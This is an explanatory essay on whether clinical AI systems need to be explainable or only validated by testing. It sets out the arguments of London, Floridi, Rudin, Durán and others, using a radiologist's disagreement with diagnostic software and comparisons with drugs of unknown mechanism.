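# Does clinical AI need to be explainable, or only validated?

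## What is the dispute about?

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that takes patient data, such as a scan or blood results, and returns a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation. Much of it relies on calculations that no clinician can follow. Doctors, philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether that matters if the software does well in tests.

A radiologist reads a chest scan and judges a small nodule to be an old scar. The hospital's software marks the same nodule as malignant and returns nothing else. If she overrules the software and it is right, a cancer keeps growing. If she defers to it and it is wrong, the patient has an unnecessary lung biopsy. If a colleague disagreed with her, she could ask what he saw, such as the edge of the nodule or some growth since last year. She might then change her mind, or notice that he had the wrong patient's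 old scan open. The software gives her no reasons to examine. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) uses Maya Krishnan's term "the reconciliation problem" for this difficulty, in which a clinician who cannot see the reasoning behind an output has no rational way to settle a disagreement with it.

### How a deep network learns

Much clinical AI software is a deep neural network. The network receives a scan as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sums, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. It passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. After many layers, the network outputs a single number between 0 and 1.

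The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. The developers train the model on scans whose correct answer they already know from a biopsy or a panel of experts. For each scan, a procedure compares the output with the known answer, calculates which way each weight must move to reduce the error, and moves it slightly that way. The errors get smaller over many thousands of scans. The developers then freeze the weights and test the model on scans not used in training.

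Training produces a list of numbers called weights, often millions of them, without anyone writing down what a cancer looks like. A single weight, such as 0.037, plays some part in the output for a great many scans and means nothing apart from the other weights. It does not stand for a feature such as a ragged edge or a history of smoking. The radiologist could read the whole list and learn nothing about the nodule she is examining.

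Hatherley and colleagues borrow Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot explain how the training data produced the model's weights. Small changes in the data, even in the order of the cases, can produce different weights. Inference opacity means that experts cannot explain why a given input led to a given output, because the model has more parameters than anyone can hold in mind.

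Such a model is usually called a black box, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even when they can see its code and parameters. The name is a little misleading, because nobody need be hiding anything. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that even the most complex program can be described completely, but the description is too long and tangled for a person to understand.

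### What test results tell the radiologist

She can have a record of how the software did on cases with known answers. Four measures are common in such records. Suppose testers run the software on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show cancer.

| Measure | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of the patients with the disease, what share does the model flag? | It flags 90 of the 100 cancers: 90% |
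| Specificity | Of the patients without the disease, what share does the model clear? | It clears 810 of the 900 other scans: 90% |
| AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | How often does a random patient with the disease score higher than a random patient without it? | The cancer scan scores higher in 95 of every 100 such pairs: 0.95 |
| Calibration | Do the stated risks match what happens? | Of 200 patients with a stated risk of 10%, about 20 have cancer |

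Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off, the score above which the software raises a flag. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but also flags more scars. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off, and the AUC is the area under that curve. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Because the AUC measures only ranking, halving every risk that a well-calibrated model reports would leave its AUC unchanged but ruin its calibration.

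The table also shows that the software raises 180 flags in those 1,000 scans, 90 on cancers and 90 on scans without one, so a flag is right half the time. This figure is useful, but the radiologist can't use it to determine whether the flag on the nodule she is examining is correct.

### Three things people call explainability

Anyone who asks for more than test results has to say what else they want, and the existing terms don't make this clear. Blackman and Veerapen found that authors use transparency, intelligibility, interpretability and explicability in ways that overlap to varying degrees with "explainability". *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adopts the phrase "umbrella term" for explicability. The term covers at least three different things.

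One kind of explainable AI is an inherently interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough that its own calculation serves as the explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that reads tissue slides, gives the example of a model that predicts a tumour's grade from the size of the cell nuclei, the count of dividing cells and the density of the glands. A pathologist already knows what those quantities are and can see from the formula how much each contributed.

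People also use the word for a post hoc explanation, where a separate method explains a black box's output after training and leaves the model unchanged. For images, the familiar form is the saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the picture that most influenced the output. For patient records, it is often feature attribution, which scores how much each input, such as age or a lab value, moved the prediction. These methods approximate the black box, so their explanations can differ from what the model computed. How closely an explanation matches the model is called its fidelity.

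The remaining use covers information about how a system's makers built and tested it, rather than about any single output. This includes whose scans they trained it on, how it performs in different groups of patients, and where it is known to fail. Innani and colleagues reserve the word "transparency" for this information. Hatherley and colleagues use the term "institutional explanations", which they take from Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning, and they include what the makers did to avoid bias and whether they worked with the clinicians who would use the product.

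An interpretable model would give the radiologist a calculation she could check. A saliency map might highlight the nodule, which she was already looking at. She might learn from the documentation that very few of the training scans came from patients with scarred lungs. That could be the most useful of the three, though it explains nothing about this scan.

### The demand for reasons before deep learning

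Physicians were asking computers for reasons long before deep networks were trained on scans. In the 1970s, programmers built "expert systems" by writing down specialists' rules. One of them, MYCIN, advised on antimicrobial therapy. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), users could ask it "Why" and "How", and it would display the chain of inferences behind its advice. But it could not give any reason to think a rule was correct. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), nobody considered this a defect at first, because getting a program to produce any readable explanation was hard enough.

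William Swartout's test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to the poisonous one. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) printed the original program's response when a user asked why it was asking for the patient's calcium level. The program replied that its goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium, which was all true but of no use to a physician.

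When a user asked why Swartout's XPLAIN program (1983) needed the potassium level, it printed a medical argument. Low potassium makes parts of the heart other than its normal pacemaker more likely to set its rhythm, which can cause ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous arrhythmia. Too much digitalis has the same effect, so the program reduces the digitalis dose when potassium is low.

The people who wrote the old program knew all this, but they left it out because the program ran without it. Swartout compares this to following a recipe to bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. XPLAIN recovered the missing reasons by having a second program write the dosing program. This automatic programmer started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals. It drew on a "domain model" of causal facts, such as the one about potassium, and on "domain principles",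 which were general methods, such as giving less of a drug when the patient has a finding that makes it more dangerous. It kept a record of each step, and other routines turned the record into English.

Swartout gave two reasons for making programs explain themselves. He wrote that a consultation between doctors is a dialogue, and that most physicians would not accept a program that only collected data and returned an answer. His second reason was safety. Rules of thumb fail in unusual cases, and an explanation can help a user notice that a system is working outside its competence.

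There was some evidence for the first point. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions scored highest, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. The low score means that the physicians did not insist on perfection. The survey did not test whether they would give up some accuracy for an explanation, so it does not show that they cared more about reasons than accuracy. The sample may also have been unrepresentative, since 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing.

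Swartout's remedy worked because somebody knew the reasons and could record them. When a network is trained on labelled scans, no programmer has reasons to record. Researchers could either restrict themselves to models that people can read or construct explanations afterwards, and the second option has been more popular. The aim has changed less than the technology. Swartout could have accepted the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's definition of explainable AI, which Hatherley and colleagues cite, as techniques that let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" these systems.

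### Four positions

The philosopher Alex John London holds that validation is enough. According to Mattioli and Pelillo's summary in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026), he argues that medicine often succeeds without robust causal models by relying on associations that have held up in testing, and that accuracy should come before giving reasons.

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) proposes explicability as an ethical principle for AI in general, in addition to the four that bioethics already uses (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice). Explicability here means that there is an answer both to how a system works and to who is responsible for the way it works.

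In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls for inherently interpretable models where the stakes are high, instead of black boxes with or without explanations.

Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations as imperfect but useful, one tool among several for a problem that no single tool will solve.

The dispute is hard to follow partly because these four positions do not all answer the same question. Rudin directly contradicts Hatherley's group about the value of post hoc explanations. But London could welcome full documentation of how a system was built and tested and still see no need for a saliency map. Floridi and his colleagues ask, among other things, for a person or company to be responsible, which does not obviously require anyone to follow the network's calculations.

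### The state of the argument

Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases in May 2024 for peer-reviewed work that argued for or against the need for explainability in clinical AI, rather than just asserting a view. They found 34 publications, spread over six years and 25 journals. Their running tally of positions for and against shows no consensus and no trend over time. London and Floridi recur as the figureheads of two camps. Blackman and Veerapen call London's camp reliabilist, after the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can explain the process. They call Floridi's camp principlist because it reasons from the principles of bioethics.

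They sort the arguments into nine themes:

- whether theoretical understanding or empirical testing has priority as a source of knowledge
- whether explainability costs performance or protects it
- autonomy and informed consent
- justice
- the trust of patients and practitioners
- due diligence and liability
- what statutes require
- whether explanations of such systems are achievable at all
- whether explanations help scientific discovery

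A tally of papers shows how opinion is divided, but not who is right. The reviewers are not neutral, since they conclude that the arguments so far do not make explainability necessary. Later work offers each side some support. Innani and colleagues report that 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology rated performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability as only recommended. Those ratings come from one specialty and concern one kind of tool. In July 2026, Mattioli and Pelillo still found the debate open, with no agreement even on what an adequate medical explanation would be.

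Blackman and Veerapen warn in their review that many arguments for explainability treat an unexplained tool as though it were autonomous, or as though the clinician had nothing else to go on. One such argument is that patients cannot appeal against a black box that allocates scarce treatment. This is a strong objection to software that allocates treatment by itself, but if a committee decides and the software's score is only one of the things it considers, patients can question the committee. An explainable tool can also be autonomous. For example, a points score that anyone can add up could trigger an automatic refusal of care.

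The warning rules out several arguments, but it does not resolve the radiologist's problem, because her software was never autonomous. She makes the final decision, and she has the scan and the patient's history. Blackman and Veerapen would have her treat the software's flag as a consultation and weigh it with everything else. But according to one of the works they quote, a physician whose diagnosis a black box contradicts may be in a "rationally irresolvable situation". She can weigh the flag using the software's test record and her own reading of the scan, but London and his critics disagree about whether that is enough.

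## Why might validated accuracy be enough?

London thinks a good enough test record can settle the matter, and that insisting on more can cost lives. He published the argument in 2019, and it starts from how little medicine knows about causes. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Explanations earn trust in fields where experts know nearly all the causes at work, such as structural engineering.
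2. Medicine is not such a field. Doctors often do not know what causes a disease or why a treatment works.
3. Where causal knowledge is this patchy, the results of careful testing are often more secure than the theories that people offer to explain them.
4. A less accurate tool misses more disease or raises more false alarms, and patients bear the harm.
5. So a general preference for simpler, less accurate models, without concrete assurance that patients gain something in return, is "simply a lethal prejudice".

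An engineer who designs a bridge knows the site, the materials and the loads, and can calculate with little error how the structure will behave. If the town asks why the piers are so thick, she can answer from the same knowledge she used to design them. London accepts that such answers are valuable because they let outsiders judge a decision, hold the expert to account for avoidable mistakes, and see that she is not just imposing her own preferences.

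Doctors are rarely in that position. According to figures London cites, about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the last large trials before approval, fail there. Researchers had some reason to expect each of those drugs to work. Drugs can also work without a known mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked.

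### When the theory was wrong

Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong.

Oncologists made a similar mistake with end-stage breast cancer. Relying on a theory about how chemotherapy drugs act, they gave patients very high doses along with a transplant of their own bone marrow. London counts this among treatments that harmed patients and used up scarce resources because a key causal claim was false.

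His other case is the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET). Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, and the trial gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinyl palmitate, a form of vitamin A, to people at high risk of lung cancer. The investigators stopped it early because the people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group.

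In all three cases, a doctor could have given a patient a sensible explanation. The cases are strong evidence that an explanation cannot replace a trial, but weaker evidence that a tested tool needs no explanation, because few people who want explainable software propose to skip testing.

London therefore also has to argue that seeing how a model works adds little once its accuracy has been tested. He reasons that these models learn associations, which may not reflect causes. He mentions a system that had learned from medical records to treat a negative cocaine test as a sign of higher readmission risk. Someone who discovers this still doesn't know what the negative test indicates, or how to keep the patient out of hospital. If the association had sounded more plausible, staff might have acted on it as though it were causal, even though nobody had tested whether it was.

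This argument works well against people who hope to learn from a model how to treat patients, but less well against people who want to inspect the model to catch mistakes. London and his critics draw opposite conclusions from the best-known example, a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk.

### Clinicians are opaque too

The demand for reasons seems to assume that human experts can give them, which London doubts. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in trials, so a doctor has to judge how a patient's age or other illnesses will change a drug's effect. It may be unclear what information she used, whether it was sound, or whether an equally qualified colleague would have agreed. London describes her judgement as an associationist model too, encoded in her brain's neural network, which other people often cannot inspect.

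A clinician can give reasons for her opinion if asked, but they may not be the real ones. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes John Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent rationalisations afterwards. Anyone who rejects software for being opaque but accepts a colleague's opinion may therefore be applying a double standard.

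London strengthens the charge by asking what "interpretable" means. Many black boxes qualify, as doctors do, if it means that someone can give a sensible reason after the fact. If it means that someone could work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time, deep networks fail, but so do most human decisions and even some linear models with enough inputs.

The radiologist could reply that even if her colleague is rationalising when he says the edge of the nodule worried him, she can still look at the edge. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard distinguish an explanation, which describes why a reasoner reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the judgement a good one. A colleague can offer a good justification even if he is wrong about how he reached his judgement, whereas the software in her hospital offers neither an explanation nor a justification.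 Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard find the comparison with humans, whose reasoning is also opaque, a powerful argument against banning opaque software, but they note that interpretable systems could still have advantages worth some sacrifice.

London also has evidence that people trust expert judgement too much. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he cites researchers such as Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes, who argued for decades that simple algorithms often outperform clinicians on specific diagnostic and predictive tasks. He adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at these tasks. This is a good reason not to prefer a doctor's verdict merely because she can offer an explanation. But the tools in that research were relatively simple, so the finding supports formulas that people can read at least as well as it supports deep networks.

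### London's conditions

None of this means that a hospital may use any program with a high AUC. London attaches conditions, and they are demanding:

- **Named uses.** Regulators limit a system to the specific tasks for which testing has shown it to be accurate, much as a drug label lists indications, and discourage other likely uses.
- **Several data sets.** Developers test the system on data that reflect the variety of real hospitals and patients, and look for the limits beyond which its accuracy breaks down.
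- **Prospective trials.** Before clinical use, researchers compare the system with standard care in trials that follow patients forward and measure outcomes that matter to them.
- **Continued audit.** Once the system is in use, somebody keeps checking its accuracy as clinical practice changes.

London also wants independent testers and strict standards enforced by regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. The radiologist's record of 1,000 scans with known answers falls well short of what he asks for. It may show how often the software is right about stored images, but the testers followed no patients and changed nobody's treatment.

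London thinks these limits can also serve some of the purposes that explanations serve in engineering. A patient who cannot follow the tool's calculation can at least know that the hospital is using it for a task at which it has proved better than the alternatives.

### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilists think a good record can justify belief in a single output. For example, they think people are justified in trusting their eyes without knowing how a retina works, because eyesight gets most things right in ordinary conditions.

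In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply "computational reliabilism" to medical software. Their example is a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. On this view, medical staff are justified in trusting a dose if the system that calculated it is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time.

Their formal definition rules out luck. Imagine two systems that have each produced a run of correct doses, one because its process is reliable and the other by chance. The next doses are more likely to be right if they come from the reliable system. A run of successes therefore isn't enough by itself, and users need other signs that the process behind it is sound. Durán and Jongsma take four such "reliability indicators" from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations:

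| Indicator | What people would do for the dosing system |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Compare its calculations with known solutions and its doses with clinical data |
| Robustness analysis | Find out whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of a poor simplification |
| History of implementations | Look at how well its design and coding methods have worked before |
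| Expert knowledge | Have specialists evaluate the system and its results |

Durán and Jongsma think this is a better basis for trust than trying to work out what happens inside the system. Suppose a second program explains the dosing system. It is also too complex for anyone to check completely, so its users need a reason to trust it, and the problem starts again. This regress threatens post hoc explanations, but it doesn't obviously apply to a points score that a doctor can add up herself.

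Durán and Jongsma say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but they also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) noticed this discrepancy in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. Durán and Jongsma (2021) repeated in *Response to our reviewers* that nobody has to open the algorithm. They added that trust comes in degrees, depending on which indicators a system has, and that the list of indicators can grow. They did not explain the sentence that Véliz and colleagues had quoted.

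The later version requires more than accuracy. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs, which is more than a track record of giving them. It sorts the indicators of reliability into three types: technical performance, the use of established scientific concepts and expertise, and scrutiny by scientists and the wider public through debate and replication.

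Durán's example of accuracy without justification is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They trained it on about 1,850 ID photographs and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. They took this as evidence against overfitting. Durán still denies that anyone could be justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network was not connected to any accepted body of knowledge about them.

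Computational reliabilism therefore only partly supports London's position. He would presumably reject the face classifier too, but for lack of proper testing. Durán wants some connection with scientific knowledge as well as test results, while London argues that medicine often has to manage without good theories.

### Reliable for which patient?

A radiologist needs to know whether the software is reliable for the nodule in front of her. A system that has proved accurate in one place can be less accurate in another, or become less accurate over time.

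Véliz and colleagues imagine a black box that rates how severe a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, so when a scan is ambiguous, the system is rightly more likely to rate the disease as serious for people with that postcode. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the system still makes the same adjustment, and some patients have operations they don't need. This overtreatment is hard to spot because a patient whose harmless tumour is removed stays well. Véliz and colleagues argue that Durán and Jongsma's indicators would miss it and that only randomised controlled trials would reveal it. The objection is weaker against London, who asks for trials and continued audit, although a trial that finished before the factory closed would not have helped.

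Durán accepts that systems may be only locally reliable, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the judgement of local clinicians.

Blackman and Veerapen argue that doctors can deal with this without explanations of individual outputs. A clinician can compare a patient with the people in the training data, just as she would with the participants in a drug trial. This could help the radiologist, but it would not help with the factory, because the people who lived near it were in the training data and the cause of their risk changed.

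A problem of principle remains even when nothing has changed. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) cites Buijsman's argument that a claim about reliability needs a method for choosing which cases to measure it on. The radiologist's software might find 90% of all cancers but far fewer of those in scarred lungs. The second figure is more relevant to a patient with scarred lungs, but it is based on fewer patients. If she counts only people exactly like this patient, she has no past cases left from which to measure accuracy.

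The philosopher Paul Humphreys raises a separate worry, that a single error can be serious enough to make a system unreliable. If a dosing system is right 9,999 times and then recommends ten times the safe dose, Humphreys would say that we should stop calling it reliable, despite its excellent success rate. Durán takes this worry seriously and attributes such errors to inadequate, incorrect or missing indicators. He discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds into its flight because engineers had reused Ariane 4 software without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket. His diagnosis helps engineers, who can add the missing check, but it is less useful to a doctor about to give the next dose, who can't tell which check is missing.

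### What clinicians do with the output

Even when doctors are justified in believing an AI's prediction, they still have to decide what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma describe software that predicts which premature babies will develop late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection. Doctors could all cite safety and still respond differently to the same warning. Some would start antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill.

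Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply to London that a diagnostic system's accuracy can help patients only if clinicians act on its output. They accuse London of assuming that greater accuracy improves health, when a better diagnosis may change nothing for the patient. They also claim that, when they wrote, there was little evidence that even the most accurate systems benefited patients.

One reason for the gap is algorithm aversion, the tendency to keep rejecting a system's advice even after seeing the system perform well, and even when following the advice would give better results. The cited studies find it most common among experts in the system's field, people who have seen the system make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. A radiologist using an opaque system could easily fit all three descriptions.

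Clinicians also do not always want accuracy most. Hatherley and his co-authors cite interviews by Cai and colleagues in which some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of a slide. The pathologists would interpret those areas themselves, so the software did not have to be very accurate. Patients may have different priorities. The same paper cites a study of citizens' juries in which participants were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings, which supports London's view.

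Hatherley and his co-authors conclude that a blanket preference for the more accurate model could also be a lethal prejudice, though they do not want to ban black boxes.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease. A black-box model detects 92% of them and an interpretable model detects 88%, so the black box finds 40 more. Suppose also that clinicians wrongly dismiss 10% of the black box's correct alerts but only 3% of the interpretable model's, and that they catch none of the cases the models miss.

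| Of 1,000 true cases (invented figures) | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Model detects | 920 | 880 |
| Clinicians dismiss | 92 | about 26 |
| Clinicians act on | 828 | about 854 |

The interpretable model now leads by about 26 patients, but this result depends on the gap between the dismissal rates. If clinicians dismissed 3% of correct alerts from both models, the black box would still lead, by about 892 patients to 854. If they dismissed 3% of the interpretable model's correct alerts, that model would lead only if they dismissed more than about 7.2% of the black box's.

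In practice, clinicians would find some of the missed cases themselves. If they found half of the cases each model missed, the total found would be 868 with the interpretable model and about 914 with the other. The interpretable model's total would rise more because it misses more cases.

The example also leaves out false alarms, which could favour either side. Clinicians who readily accept an interpretable model's correct alerts may accept more of its wrong ones too. Véliz and colleagues call the tendency to overestimate a system's reliability "automation complacency", and they leave open whether opacity reduces or increases it.

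One possible answer is London's proposal that medical schools teach more statistics so that doctors can use these systems intelligently. If doctors dismiss 92 correct diagnoses because they dislike the source, the fault is arguably theirs. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that even if the preference for interpretable tools is a prejudice, designers have to account for it while it lasts. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether training could lower the dismissal rate, and how long that would take.

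London's conclusion also has an exception. He condemns a preference for simpler models only when nobody has concrete assurance that patients gain something to offset the lost accuracy. The figures in the table would provide such assurance if they were real. Hatherley and his co-authors argue that such cases are possible but don't show how common they are.

### Evidence that would decide it

Tests on stored scans can supply only the first row of the table. To fill in the other rows, researchers would have to observe clinicians using both models. They could randomly assign hospitals to the black box, the interpretable model or usual care, and record every alert, what the clinician did about it, and what the patient turned out to have. The usual-care group matters because both models might be worse than usual care. A trial comparing only the black box with usual care would satisfy London's condition,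 but it could not show whether the interpretable model would have helped more patients.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, extend computational reliabilism by treating the clinician and the software as a single process and asking how reliable the pair is. One sign of reliability is "complementarity", when the pair makes fewer errors than either the clinician or the software alone. They warn that a pair can pass this test and still perform poorly if both members were worse alone, and that a good overall result can hide failures in particular groups of patients. Complementarity can be measured only after the true diagnoses are known, so a hospital could use it to help choose between the two models, but the radiologist could not use it to decide whether to follow today's flag.

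A useful trial would have to measure unnecessary biopsies as well as treated cancers, and the extra time clinicians spend on each case. It would also have to run long enough for clinicians to see the software make some mistakes, since their dismissal rate might change after the first week.

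## Is a black-box model like a drug of unknown mechanism?

London's argument relies partly on drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. The comparison runs in three steps:

1. Doctors are right to prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials show that patients do better with them.
2. A black-box model is like such a drug. Nobody can follow how it gets from a scan to a result, but people can test the results.
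3. So doctors may also be right to use a black-box model that has done well in equally good tests.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) make almost the same argument in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*. They add that clinicians should know which kinds of cases a system is more likely to get wrong, and that people learn this by measuring its performance.

Drugs of unknown mechanism and black-box models leave different things unknown. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a review of methods for studying drugs, defines a drug's mechanism of action as the biological interaction that produces its effect, including the targets or pathways involved. For some drugs, nobody has found that interaction. The developers of a black-box model, by contrast, have all its weights, but they may not know whether the pattern in those weights relates to the disease or to something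 like the make of the scanner.

Drugs and black-box models are often tested differently too. In a drug trial, researchers give some patients the drug and others a placebo or the usual treatment, and count how many recover in each group. The radiologist's software has had no such trial, so it doesn't yet meet the condition in the third step.

### What people know about the drugs

| Drug | Came into use | What doctors knew then | What researchers know now |
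|---|---|---|---|
| Ether, an early general anaesthetic | 1846 | Patients who breathed it slept through surgery | Many anaesthetics act on known proteins in nerve cells, but how this removes consciousness is unsettled |
| Paracetamol | 1890s, widely from the 1950s | It eased pain and fever | It seems to act largely in the brain and spinal cord, but researchers disagree about the targets |
| Aspirin | 1899 | It eased pain, fever and inflammation | It blocks the enzymes that make prostaglandins, as John Vane's work in 1971 showed |
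| Lithium | 1949 | It calmed patients with mania | There are several candidate mechanisms and no agreement |
| Metformin | 1957 | It lowered blood sugar in diabetes | It reduces the glucose that the liver releases, but researchers dispute how |

Aspirin's mechanism is now known. Vane's discovery that aspirin blocks prostaglandin production also helped explain why the drug irritates the stomach, since prostaglandins protect the stomach lining.

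Lithium is still a good example of a drug whose mechanism is unknown. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, note that randomised trials support its use in bipolar disorder. Researchers have a list of possible mechanisms but can't tell which ones help the patient and which only cause side effects. A paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote gives a similar example, gastric bypass for obesity, which surgeons perform without fully understanding why it works.

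But doctors know more about such drugs than "unknown mechanism" suggests. They know that the kidneys remove lithium from the body and that the effective dose is close to a harmful one, so they monitor its level in the blood. They understand how paracetamol damages the liver better than how it relieves pain. After an overdose, the liver turns some of the drug into a poison faster than it can neutralise the poison. The antidote, acetylcysteine, restores the substance that the liver needs to neutralise it.

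The equivalent for the radiologist would be knowing which scans the software gets wrong and what to do about them. A defender of black boxes who cites paracetamol should be asked whether anyone knows this about the model.

### How common such drugs are

In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) classed the mechanism as "unclear" for 49 of the 583 new drugs (8.4%) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2013 and 2023. They did the same for 12 of the 424 (2.8%) that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved.

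These percentages are a rough guide. They leave out older drugs such as lithium, and a drug can have a known target that turns out not to be why patients improve. Lau and Seifert think the difference between the agencies suggests the FDA is more willing to accept treatments people don't fully understand. But 32 of the 49 drugs were approved only by the FDA, and companies don't always apply to both agencies, so the difference may partly reflect where they applied.

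The FDA does not require a known mechanism if a drug is safe and has some efficacy, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*. The EMA's 12 approvals suggest that it has no absolute requirement either. Both support the first step of the argument. However, the same review says that companies may be able to shorten or skip phase II, the middle stage of human trials, if they understand the mechanism well.

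Some drugs reach patients without a known mechanism because of how researchers find them. *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development* contrasts searches that start from a known target with phenotypic screening, in which researchers look for substances that have the effect they want and may work out the target later, or never. This is a bit like training a network, where developers keep whatever weights give the right answers. But a substance that passes the screen still needs years of testing.

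### Whether results carry over to another hospital

Doctors can often rely on a drug trial done abroad. Another paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote argues that this isn't true of models, because the patients, equipment or practice where a model is used may differ from those it was built on, a problem called distribution shift. Its example is a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training but couldn't grade many of the photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

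Blackman and Veerapen reply that people can find such weaknesses by looking at how developers built and trained a model, without explanations of its outputs. They add that a model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. The Thai example supports them, since staff don't need a saliency map to notice that a photograph is too dark.

Drug trials have a milder version of the same problem. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) points out that trial populations are often unrepresentative and that results do not always generalise. But human bodies vary less from one hospital to the next than cameras, scanners and record-keeping do. A hospital therefore has more reason to run its own tests on a model, interpretable or not, than on lithium.

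### Which facts went into the decision

A third paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review argues that lithium is a poor comparison, because a doctor who uses a black-box model does not know which factors it weighed, or how heavily. A doctor who prescribes lithium does know why she chose it for a particular patient. She might decide against it, for example, if hardly anyone of the patient's age took part in the trials.

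This objection compares the model with the doctor, but the original argument compares it with the drug. The radiologist can know why she chose the software, just as the doctor knows why she chose lithium. The radiologist can also compare her patient with the people in the training data, as Blackman and Veerapen suggest.

The objection still has some force, because a lithium tablet is the same for everyone, while the software gives a different answer for each patient. The radiologist must combine that answer with what she knows. Suppose the software flags a heavy smoker, its flags are right half the time, and heavy smoking doubles the odds of cancer in patients like hers. If the software did not factor in smoking, she should raise her estimate from 1 in 2 to 2 in 3. If it did, she should leave the estimate alone, because raising it would count smoking twice.

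A list of the software's inputs would settle this if smoking is not on the list and the scan shows no sign of it. If the software also reads the patient's records, she will know that smoking may have affected the output, but not by how much. An explanation of that single output could show her, and this use for an explanation does not arise when prescribing lithium.

### Whether the product stays the same

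Lithium carbonate is the same compound it was decades ago, but developers can retrain a model every month. A trial of last year's version may therefore be poor evidence about this year's.

Developers can deal with this by freezing the model and testing each new version before release. Every copy of a frozen version is identical. Unlike a molecule, a model that misses cancers in scarred lungs can sometimes be repaired.

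Retesting is easier for drugs, however. A company that makes a generic copy has to show that its tablets contain the same active ingredient and deliver it to the blood at about the same rate and in the same amount, but it usually doesn't have to prove again that patients recover. Nobody can establish that two versions of a model are equally safe by comparing their network weights. Developers have to run both versions on patient data, and may need another trial if the outputs differ much.

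### Machines that need trained operators

Cinà and colleagues say the comparison with drugs "seems misguided". They point to radiography machines, which only specialists may operate. They argue that medicine already expects users of complex tools to know something about how the tools work, because people want to control how they fail.

The contrast between drugs and black-box models is weaker than some suggest. Anyone who prescribes lithium has to know about its risks. Similarly, a radiographer has to know that a patient who moves will blur the image and that too low an exposure will make it grainy, but she doesn't have to be able to design the detector. A hospital could give radiologists similar training in AI software if someone had found out when the software fails.

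But if a radiography machine fails in a new way, the radiographer can call an engineer who understands its parts and can trace the fault. The developers of a black box can confirm that it is making mistakes and retrain it, perhaps without ever learning the cause.

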